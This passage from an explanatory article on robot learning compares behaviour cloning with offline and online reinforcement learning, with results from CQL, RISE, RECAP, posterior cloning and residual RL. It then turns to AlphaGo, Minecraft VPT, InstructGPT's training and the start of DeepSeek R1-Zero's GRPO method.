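| 10,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

These are worst cases rather than predictions, but they suggest that cloning can be the better choice when there are few recordings, even if the demonstrator makes mistakes.

If the demonstrator is perfect, C* is 1 and the fixed term disappears. Kumar and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no method can then guarantee a shortfall smaller than about |S|H/N. Cloning already achieves this, apart from the factor ι. Every recorded action was right, so cloning loses reward only in situations that the recordings don't include. Recorded rewards don't help, because there are none for those situations.

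N counts steps, so n demonstrations of about H steps each make N about nH, and |S|H/N becomes about |S|/n, which does not depend on the length of the task. This fits the result of Foster and colleagues that task length need not matter when the demonstrator is consistent. A long task therefore gives offline RL no advantage over cloning when the demonstrator is perfect, but it does when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because the fixed term doubles when the task is twice as long.

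### Conditions that favour offline RL

Kumar and colleagues identified several conditions in which offline RL should do better than cloning even when the demonstrations are nearly perfect. One is that the task has few *critical* situations, where only a few actions will work. For example, a robot can approach a cup in many ways, but it has to close the gripper correctly. In non-critical situations, many actions are nearly as good as the best one and the rest are clearly worse, so offline RL can do well just by using the rewards to rule out the bad ones. Cloning copies everything the demonstrator did, including the occasional bad action.

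In critical situations, the two methods do about equally well. Kumar and colleagues proved that a form of offline RL has a guarantee at least as good as cloning's if an attempt contains about one critical situation on average. The proof assumes that the recordings include every action in every situation several times, which is unrealistic for a robot arm. It also doesn't apply to a task like walking along a cliff edge, where one wrong step anywhere is fatal.

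Offline RL can also help if the task starts differently than it did in most recordings. Suppose most recordings begin with the shirt in the middle of the table, but the robot finds it near the edge. The best policy then spends much of its time in situations that are rare in the recordings, so C* is above 1 even if every recorded action was perfect.

Noisy recordings can be an advantage for offline RL if they cover the situations that the best policy regularly meets. A demonstrator who sometimes strays from the best route records mistakes and their consequences, and offline RL can learn to avoid them. Assuming enough coverage, Kumar and colleagues derived a bound on offline RL's loss that grows with √H, whereas the bound for cloning perfect demonstrations grows with H. However, their √H bound is larger than 1, the most any policy can lose in this setting, so the experiments are better evidence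 that noisy recordings can be an advantage.

### Manipulation, mazes and games

The most striking experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer and take out an object. In two of the three versions, something blocked the drawer. For each version, a program recorded 5,000 successful attempts. A noisy variant of the program recorded another 5,000 attempts, many of which failed. Kumar and colleagues used CQL for offline RL:

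| What blocks the drawer | Cloning, successful recordings | CQL, successful recordings | CQL, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Another drawer | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Nothing | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the noisy recordings. Switching from cloning to CQL on the successful recordings added between 9 and 32 percentage points. Training CQL on the same number of noisy recordings instead added at least another 40 points.

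These demonstrators were programs, though. Park and Levine point out that the actions of earlier scripted demonstrators varied mostly because of random noise and depended less on past actions than people's do. A person's mistakes may therefore provide less useful coverage than the same number of random mistakes.

The other tasks gave more mixed results. In the mazes, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a fixed goal, and a program supplied the demonstrations. In the remaining tasks, a simulated hand learned from human demonstrations. All of the recordings showed skilled behaviour.

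| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% |
| Large maze | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium maze, recordings from varied starts | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Large maze, recordings from varied starts | 1.3% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Hammering a nail (human) | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Opening a door (human) | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Twirling a pen (human) | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
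| Moving a ball (human) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CQL beat behaviour cloning most clearly in the medium maze with varied starts, where the robot's starting point differed from most of those in the recordings. On the human tasks, neither method was clearly better, because the differences between them were no larger than the variation across only three training runs.

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with cloning on seven Atari games, using recordings of a game-playing program late in its training. Tuned CQL scored higher in five games, and cloning scored higher in *Pong* and *Q\*bert*. They then replaced half of CQL's data with the program's earliest, mostly random play. CQL still beat a clone of the skilled play in the same five games, with about twice the clone's score in *Seaquest*.

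Without tuning, CQL was usually no better than cloning and often worse. Kumar and colleagues tuned it without letting the policy attempt the task, by watching how the estimated values changed during training. Values that kept falling suggested overfitting, so they made the network less flexible and used an earlier version of the policy. Values that levelled off suggested underfitting, so they made the network more flexible. Tuning raised CQL's success rate in the medium maze from 20.8% to 55.9%. They also gave cloning some advantage by testing its policies on the task and reporting the best one.

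### Why good values can still produce a bad policy

When offline RL did worse than cloning, as on robomimic's human recordings, researchers usually blamed inaccurate values. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park, Frans and colleagues tested this explanation in eight simulated settings, including walking, mazes and manipulation. They trained the values first and then the policy, and varied the amount of data for each separately.

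How the policy used the values often mattered more than how the method learned them. One common approach is weighted cloning, with the weight

$$w=e^{\alpha\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's *advantage*, or how much better it turns out than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. The number α sets how strongly the policy favours actions with a high advantage. The main alternative adjusts the policy's actions directly to raise their estimated value, with a penalty for straying from the recordings. It matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 comparisons. In one walking task with highly exploratory data, it scored 191, while weighted cloning scored 99.

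Park and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Weighted cloning can only copy or blend recorded actions, while the alternative can go slightly beyond them. A few examples can also dominate training. If α is 1, an action with an advantage of 10 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with an advantage of 2. Finally, because every weight is positive, a flexible network with limited data can also learn to reproduce the bad actions.

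The other main problem was unfamiliar situations. The researchers let trained policies practise and compared their actions with those of a near-optimal policy. In many tasks, practice made the policies more accurate in the situations they reached themselves but hardly changed their accuracy in the recorded ones. This suggests that they had already learned most of what they could from the recordings.

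Wider coverage should therefore help, even if it means recording worse actions. When Park and colleagues added noise to the demonstrators' actions in two tasks, the offline RL policies generally improved. Performance also improved in many tasks when the running policy adjusted each action towards a higher estimated value.

### Using people's play and failures

In the maze, both recordings pass through the same point E, but two camera recordings of a robot almost never contain exactly the same situation, so there may be no obvious place to join them. Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that standard offline RL often failed for this reason. Its value estimates were fairly accurate near the recorded data. But it chose among actions proposed by a clone, and these were often too similar to include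 the action that would have joined two recordings.

The RISE method makes the proposals more varied in two ways. It penalises the clone for changing its behaviour sharply between similar situations. It also uses an image-recognition network to find pairs of similar-looking recorded situations, and adds the action from one as a possible action in the other.

RISE needs no hand-written reward. Every step in a good demonstration gets a reward of 1 and every other step gets 0, so an action is valuable if it leads back to a situation the good demonstrations cover. The extra recordings can be failed attempts or "play", in which a person moves objects around without trying to complete the task.

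| Task | Extra recordings | Cloning, good recordings only | Cloning, all recordings | Standard offline RL | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square peg (simulated) | Play | 18.7% | 0% | 19.6% | 50.7% |
| Piece assembly (simulated) | Play | 14.7% | 2.0% | 16.3% | 70.7% |
| Threading (simulated) | Play | 17.3% | 0% | 9.8% | 22.7% |
| Mug clean-up (simulated) | Flawed attempts | 31.3% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 40.7% |
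| Lampshade (real) | Play | 17.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| Cloth folding (real) | Play | 0% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Table leg (real) | Flawed attempts | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |

So offline RL can benefit from human recordings, but the tests with play data favoured it. The good demonstrations started from a narrow range of positions, while the play recordings covered the wider range on which the robot was tested. Extra demonstrations from that wider range would also have helped cloning, though they take more skill and time to record than play. Making the proposals more varied also has a drawback, because some movements need precision. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have to judge where precision matters, and that some good and flawed recordings are too different to join even with these changes.

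### When the demonstrations are already good

More recent comparisons also suggest that reinforcement learning's advantage over cloning depends on the data. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) trained policies on data from robots with different bodies. With skilled recordings of forward movement, cloning scored 63.31 and IQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, scored 63.39. With a dataset of mostly suboptimal behaviour, cloning scored 49.71 and IQL scored 54.61.

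*MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) reused robomimic's recordings from six operators to train policies that learn from camera images. Its method predicts the results of whole chunks of actions, simulates about 100 steps ahead, and picks the chunk with the highest estimated value from several proposed by a clone. On the nut-fitting task, it succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 68% for cloning with action chunks and 55% for two other offline RL methods. Its four-point lead over cloning is small compared with the variation between training runs. On the easier can task, cloning succeeded 97% of the time and the new method 95%.

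The new method also tied with cloning, at 80%, on ten longer manipulation tasks called LIBERO-10. The demonstrators had mostly done each task the same way, so the clone's proposals were very similar and choosing the best one made little difference.

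## How does practice with a reward improve a cloned policy?

Offline RL can recombine what people recorded, but it can't find out what would have happened if someone had gripped the cup differently. A policy that practises can try the new grip and learn from the result. But many tasks give a reward only at the end, for success, so a policy that starts with random movements may never receive one.

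Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each from five options. A random policy succeeds about once in 9.8 million attempts (5¹⁰). At a minute per attempt, a robot would need about 19 years of non-stop practice, on average, to succeed once. Until then every attempt earns the same return, which gives no evidence that any action is better than another. A cloned policy that gets each choice right 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰), so it can produce successes to compare with failures within minutes.

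### Three uses for demonstrations

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to clone them and then let the clone practise, as in this example. But the clone is only the starting point, and ordinary RL does nothing to preserve what it learned from the demonstrations. The policy may forget the later stages of a task while it is still practising the early ones.

One way to prevent this is to keep the demonstrations in the training data. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues did so in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2018), using between 3 and 12 human recordings of each of 42 Atari games. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, using a large store of the program's own attempts. New attempts normally push out old ones, but Hester and colleagues kept the human recordings in the store permanently. They also added a loss that applies only to those recordings:

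$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+m(a)\big]-Q(s,a_D)$$

Here a_D is the demonstrator's action, and m(a) is zero for that action and a fixed positive number for every other action. The loss reaches zero only when the demonstrator's action has the highest value by at least that margin. Without this loss, the network could give high values to actions nobody had tried, a problem offline RL also faces.

In 41 of the 42 games, this method scored higher over the first million steps of practice than a similar algorithm without demonstrations. The other algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The method beat the best human recording in 14 games. The added loss may have limited its scores in some of the others, because that loss keeps favouring the demonstrator's action even after practice has revealed a better one.

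Demonstrations can also act as an anchor. The policy practises, but a KL penalty charges it for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the clone. The policy then maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

where J(π) is the average return and λ sets the price of departing from the reference. As Amin and colleagues note, this problem has a well-known solution:

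$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}$$

A(s, a) is the action's advantage under the reference policy. The exponential comes from balancing this advantage against a penalty. Moving a little more probability onto an action gains the action's advantage but adds a penalty of λ times the log of the ratio between its current probability and its reference probability, plus a constant. At the best policy, the gain and the penalty balance for every action, so the log of the ratio equals A/λ plus a constant. The solution is exact for a single decision, but in a longer task it gives one round of improvement, because the advantages change once the policy does.

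Suppose the clone grips the sleeve 70% of the time and pauses 30% of the time, and pausing makes the fold two seconds slower. The penalised policy grips 74% of the time if λ is 10 seconds, 95% if λ is 1 second, and 99% if λ is half a second. But the formula multiplies the clone's probabilities, so an action the clone never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

### Go with and without human games

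The best-known example of cloning followed by practice is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described it in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a network on 30 million positions from games that people had played online, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this practice, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original clone.

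AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible continuations, and the clone suggested better moves for this search than the practised network. The researchers attributed this to people choosing a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one. Practice still helped, because another network learned to judge who was winning by training on games that the practised network played against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

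Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that it began with random moves and searched ahead from each position. Its network learned to predict which move the search would select and who would win. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol.

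AlphaGo Zero also had a new network design and a new training method, so that match is not a clean test of whether human games help. Two other comparisons come closer. The researchers trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted people's moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method but started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs, lost 89 of 100 games to a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

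Learning without human demonstrations worked in Go for reasons that don't apply to a robot folding shirts. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and one side wins every game, so it earns rewards even when it plays badly. It can also play millions of games in a perfect simulation.

### Learning Minecraft from web video

In the video game *Minecraft*, rewards can be very far away. Skilled players need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe. There are many videos of people playing, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with this in three stages:

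1. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while the researchers recorded their keys and mouse movements. A model learned to infer each action from the images before and after it. This is easier than deciding what to do, because the result of the action is already visible.
2. The model labelled about 70,000 hours of web video, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to predict the labelled actions.
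3. The policy practised, with a reward for each item that a player needs on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The contractors earned $20 an hour, so their labelled recordings cost about $40,000. At the same rate, recording 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million. The researchers estimated that 100 hours of contractors' recordings, costing $2,000, would have been enough for most of their results.

The cloned policies rarely got beyond stone tools. After practice, the best policy found diamonds in 20% of ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and time limit found diamonds in 15% of games and made the pickaxe in 12%. A policy that practised from scratch earned almost no reward and never learned the first step, collecting logs, reliably.

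The KL penalty was also important. Without it, a policy that started from the clone got no further than making a crafting table, one of the first items. The researchers' explanation is that while the policy was improving at chopping wood, it forgot the later skills that it had not yet had a chance to use.

### π\*0.6: practice on real robots

Real robots can't make millions of practice attempts, and someone has to tidy up after each one. In November 2025, Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, a method that gets large improvements from hundreds of attempts per task. They used it to train π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model, to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso.

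They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the task they wanted to improve. After that, they repeated these steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake, as in DAgger, and shows it how to recover.
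2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the recordings so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The value function is used to label each action "positive" or "negative", and the policy trains on everything, with the label as an extra input.

When the robot is working, the input always says "positive".

The value function is needed because mistakes often have delayed effects. Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle and then can't fit it into the machine. If the value function predicts more remaining steps after the grasp than before it, the grasp is treated as the mistake.

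The reward is −1 for every step until the attempt ends, with a large extra penalty for failure. The value V of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage of an action compares the prediction made before it with what happened over the next N steps:

$$A=(r_t+\dots+r_{t+N-1})+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain, and ten steps later it predicts that 80 remain. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because the robot made twenty steps' worth of progress in ten. If the robot fumbled and the second prediction were 95 instead, the advantage would be −5. For practice on a particular task, Amin and colleagues calculated the advantage over 50 steps, which is one second on their robots.

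Amin and colleagues labelled an action positive if its advantage was above a threshold, which they usually set so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own attempts qualified. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% qualified, which favours the fastest movements. They labelled every human correction positive, whatever the value function predicted. This assumes that operators correct well, and the researchers acknowledge that operators sometimes don't.

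Feeding the policy a label is closely related to the KL-penalised solution in reinforcement learning. The reference policy is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the recordings. As with π0.7's quality labels, asking for "positive" multiplies each action's reference probability by the chance that the action has that label, whereas the KL-penalised solution multiplies it by the exponential of the advantage. Both methods raise the probability of better actions without moving far from the recorded behaviour, and a policy of this form is, in theory, never worse than the reference.

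The value function learns only from how each recorded attempt ended, so it estimates the usual outcome from a situation rather than the best possible one. Amin and colleagues accepted this limitation because the simpler method was reliable.

### What the practice achieved

Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with the same model after it had trained on demonstrations of the task but before it practised. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. Success rates passed 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

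The improvement on those two tasks came from both practice and extra human help. For espresso, Amin and colleagues used 414 attempts by the robot alone and 429 that included human corrections. Folding T-shirts and shorts is a better test of practice alone, because the robot received no corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of successful folds per hour by 50%.

Progress was not always steady. On box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. Each round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections.

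Two other RL methods trained on the same recordings did much worse on T-shirts and shorts. One, cloning weighted by advantage, succeeded fairly often but produced slow policies. Amin and colleagues point out that this method effectively discards much of the data, whereas labels let the policy learn from bad actions too. The other was a version of PPO, a common RL algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The setting was difficult for PPO because it normally needs fresh attempts after every few updates, which a real robot can't supply.

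The researchers also tested whether RECAP could correct one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, and they laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy get this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Cloning alone can't correct such a mistake, because copying the robot's own attempts would only train the policy to repeat it.

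It is less clear that the robot did this without help. According to the main text, it learned without corrections or further demonstrations, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for this test, alongside about 1,000 without. The test also covered only one shirt in one starting position.

RECAP still depends on people to judge the attempts and reset the scene. Each round of training also took about 200 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, although running the finished policy takes no more computing than before.

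### When the clone never tries the right action

Amin and colleagues describe their system as fairly naive about exploration. It tries new things only through the policy's own randomness and the operators' corrections. This works if the clone sometimes does the right thing, but *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary cloning doesn't guarantee that it will.

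Suppose that in some situation the demonstrator lifts the hem 5% of the time, and the recordings include that situation 20 times. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that lifting the hem never appears. In that case, a clone that matches the recorded frequencies gives it a probability of zero. If the rest of the task depends on lifting the hem, the clone can't learn this from practice, because it never tries it.

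Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that this can happen at least half the time when demonstrations are scarce. In their example, even the best policy that uses only the clone's actions does worse than the demonstrator. They also describe two tasks in which the clone's attempts look identical, so any learner that relies on those attempts will perform badly on at least one of them.

The proof assumes a short list of situations and exact frequencies. A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability is nearly as bad. If the clone takes an action a thousandth as often as the demonstrator does, it needs about a thousand times as many attempts before it takes that action once.

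An obvious remedy is to make the clone act at random now and then. But this also adds mistakes in situations where the clone was already right, so the random actions have to be rare, and then they take a long time to find anything. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness only where the recordings leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. If a situation has K possible actions, and the recordings show it n times with action a taken n_a times, they use the probability

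$$\frac{n_a+1}{n+K}$$

This is the average over all the demonstrators who could have produced the recordings, assuming every pattern of behaviour was equally likely beforehand. If there are four possible actions and two recordings, and both show gripping, then gripping gets a probability of 3/6, or 50%, and each of the other actions gets 17%. If there are 200 recordings and all show gripping, it gets 98.5% and the others get 0.5% each.

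The final policy follows this rule a small part of the time and the ordinary clone the rest. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that its guaranteed performance before practice is the same as the clone's, apart from a constant factor. It also tries all of the demonstrator's possible actions often enough for practice to find them, and no method with the same guarantee can do much better.

A robot arm has too many possible movements to count, so the researchers instead train a group of networks on different random samples of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions differ. They then train the policy on the recorded actions with random noise added, using more noise where the predictions differ more. This method needs no reward and only a small change to ordinary cloning.

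In one set of tests, the policy made 2,000 practice attempts in simulation, and a second network learned from them to estimate the value of each action. The robot then sampled several actions from the policy at each step and took the one with the highest estimated value. The kitchen tasks in the table come from LIBERO and the others from robomimic:

| Task | Clone before practice | Posterior cloning before practice | Clone after | Clone with equal noise everywhere, after | Posterior cloning after |
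|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 71.0% | 69.7% | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Can | 43.1% | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Square nut | 17.9% | 18.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2% | 23.5% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

The two kinds of clone were about equally good before practice. Afterwards, they differed a lot on the kitchen tasks, where one policy had to learn all 16, and only a little on the can and nut tasks. With other RL methods, posterior cloning often reached the same success rate with about half as much practice and never did clearly worse.

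Wagenmaker and colleagues also cloned ten human demonstrations of using a real robot arm to put a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, while the posterior clone improved from 7 to 13. With so few trials, the size of the difference is uncertain.

On the cube task, at least, the wider range of actions helped by giving the robot better actions to choose from, not by making practice more informative. The researchers tested this by using one policy to practise and another to propose actions afterwards. When the ordinary clone practised and the posterior clone proposed the actions, the robot succeeded 82.7% of the time, about as often as when the posterior clone did both. With the roles reversed, it succeeded only 29.4% of the time.

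### Small corrections to a frozen model

Retraining a large robot model by RL is expensive and can damage what it has learned. Several newer methods leave the model unchanged and train a small policy that adjusts its movements. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the large model outputs a movement and the small policy adds a correction of limited size. Half of the data in each training step comes from the large model's past successes, which replace the human demonstrations used in deep Q-learning from demonstrations.

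The small policies learned to succeed over 95% of the time in simulation on each of more than 120 tasks, but each policy could do only one task. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained the large model to copy demonstrations by the small policies. Recordings of perfect performances would have contained few recoveries, so the researchers let the large model act for a random number of steps before the small policy took over. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, training this way raised one model's average success rate from 93.4% to 97.2% and another's from 91.8% to 99.2%.

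*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds human corrections to this approach. People correct some aspects of a movement consistently and others haphazardly. On one task, the corrections to an arm's most variable joint were about three times as spread out as those to its most consistent one. BEE trains a network to predict the typical correction and how much corrections vary. The small policy has to stay close to the typical correction where people are consistent, but is freer to depart from it to increase the reward where they are not.

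The table compares BEE with the cloned model it starts from and with two other methods, steering and RLT. Steering changes only the random numbers from which the frozen model generates its movements. RLT, like BEE, trains a small policy with human corrections, but it treats all parts of a correction alike.

| Task | Clone | Steering | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
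| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

BEE averaged 91.2%, compared with 38.8% for the clone. Steering barely helped on most tasks, perhaps because it can only select among movements that the frozen model already produces. On the phone charger task, RLT did worse than the clone but recovered with about three times as much practice.

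The improvements took little robot time, at most 70 practice attempts per task, but a lot of human attention. Zhao and colleagues began with about 20 recorded attempts containing corrections, and people controlled the robot for 12% to 65% of the practice time. Half of each training batch came from stored corrections. The cloned policy was trained without this extra data, so comparing the two policies doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The charger and cloth results cover only the final, delicate part of each task.

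### Practising with failed or damaged demonstrations

A policy that can learn from its own successes and failures may not need good demonstrations. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) use flawed recordings that show situations but not actions. Their program works out the missing actions by experimenting. It follows the demonstrator while that seems useful and relies on its own experience once it can do better. It obtained up to 130% more reward than deep Q-learning without demonstrations.

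Cago, the method in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, uses demonstrations as a series of intermediate goals. It counts how often the robot has come close to each state in a demonstration and finds the latest state that the robot reaches regularly. It then picks a goal near that state, sometimes slightly beyond it. The robot tries to reach the goal, then a policy cloned from the demonstrations takes over and explores further for the rest of the attempt. As the robot improves, the goals move towards the end of the demonstration.

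The main policy gets a higher reward when it seems to need fewer steps to reach the goal, and it never copies the demonstrator's actions, so it can take a shorter route than the person did. It practises mostly inside a learned model that predicts what its actions would do, which reduces the number of real attempts.

To test how much the quality of the recordings matters, the researchers damaged them in three ways: by deleting 20% of the observations, by adding noise to the demonstrator's actions, and by replacing 20% of the actions with random ones. These are the success rates after a million steps of practice in simulation:

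| Task | Original | Observations deleted | Noisy actions | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing with a stick | 99% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Taking a nut off a peg | 80% | 77% | 88% | 96% |
| Turning a pen in the hand | 82% | 88% | not tested | not tested |

The damage hardly hurt performance, and on the nut task the policy did better with recordings that included random actions. The researchers think the resulting detours showed the robot more of the situations it might meet, much as noisy recordings helped offline RL in the drawer tasks. In further tests where 30% or 50% of the demonstrations were failures, Cago still performed well, while the four methods they compared it with got much worse.

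Cago still needed some successful demonstrations. A separate network uses them to learn what the finished task should look like, and someone or something has to identify which attempts succeeded. The clone that explores also learns from the demonstrations, and removing this clone slowed learning considerably. Each practice attempt also has to begin from the same starting position as one of the recordings, which is easy in a simulator but harder with a real crumpled shirt.

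## Do language models still need human demonstrations?

Developers begin training a language model by behaviour cloning. In pretraining, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the objective as the average log probability of each token given the tokens before it. Developers use the same formula to train a robot to predict an operator's movements. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies this objective to a smaller set of chosen examples, usually questions with good answers.

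Text differs from robotics in several ways that favour copying. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), while all public robot recordings total perhaps 20,000 hours. A vast number of people wrote that text, often about subjects they knew well, although they also passed on their shared misconceptions. The effect of each action is also certain, because choosing a token just adds it to the text, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025).

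A program can also check some answers, by comparing the result of a calculation with the known answer or running a piece of code against tests. This lets a model practise millions of times without anyone watching or resetting the task between attempts.

### InstructGPT: demonstrations, then preferences

A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Given a request for a cake recipe, it may continue with the comments that would follow such a request on a forum. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this in GPT-3. The result was InstructGPT, which they trained in three stages:

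1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to predict the answers by SFT.
2. The contractors ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict which of two answers they would prefer, much as T-REX learns from ranked recordings.
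3. The SFT model practised on 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. A KL penalty kept it close to the SFT model. Nobody wrote or ranked answers for this stage.

Raters most liked the answers from the InstructGPT models, which had been trained further with reinforcement learning. Next came the SFT model, then GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt, and last GPT-3 without examples. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, in 73% of comparisons with the SFT model of the same size and 85% of those with GPT-3. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. People who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

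This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the later stages also used far more human judgements. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from, whereas writing an answer gives one demonstration.

RL also made the model worse at some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this damage by continuing to train on pretraining text during RL, so cloning human text was still useful at that stage. They also saw the mismatch between prediction and performance that Park and Levine found with robots. After one pass through the demonstrations, the SFT model got worse at predicting held-out answers, but people's ratings of its own answers kept improving with further passes.

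### Why judging can be easier than writing

Judging a summary may be easier than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. This doesn't immediately explain why a reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues note that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the rankings it learned from, and that the policy's own attempts add none. They proved that, if the policy and the reward model are equally flexible and training is perfect, learning a reward and then maximising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the rankings.

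In practice, training a reward model first works better than training the policy directly on human rankings. Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods on summarising posts, using the same starting model, rankings and training algorithm. The direct method raised the probability of each preferred summary relative to the rejected one. In the other method, a reward model trained on the rankings scored 25 new summaries of each post, and the policy was trained on the best and worst of them. The reward-model method won about 10 to 12 percentage points more of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used less of the data.

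Their explanation is that a learner can use a simple rule for judging behaviour in place of a complicated rule for acting. For example, it can recognise a good route through a maze by checking that the route reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but to walk the route it has to know which way to turn at every junction. If the simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn, RL can then search only among policies that do well by some simple rule.

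In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones. If this explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is no easier than writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, learning a reward first gained only about one percentage point. They then scored summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a human-written reference. A judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The reward model gave no advantage in this test.

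The evidence is indirect and comes from one kind of task, and Swamy and colleagues don't rule out that other factors contribute. They also expect the gap to close with enough data, because the rankings would eventually determine the right action everywhere.

### Reasoning without worked solutions

When a program can check the answer, nobody has to judge it either. In January 2025, DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, which learned to reason by RL without SFT. It started from the pretrained version of V3 and wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer earned one reward if its final result was correct and another for putting the reasoning and the result in the right places.

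The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the answers to one question with each other:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

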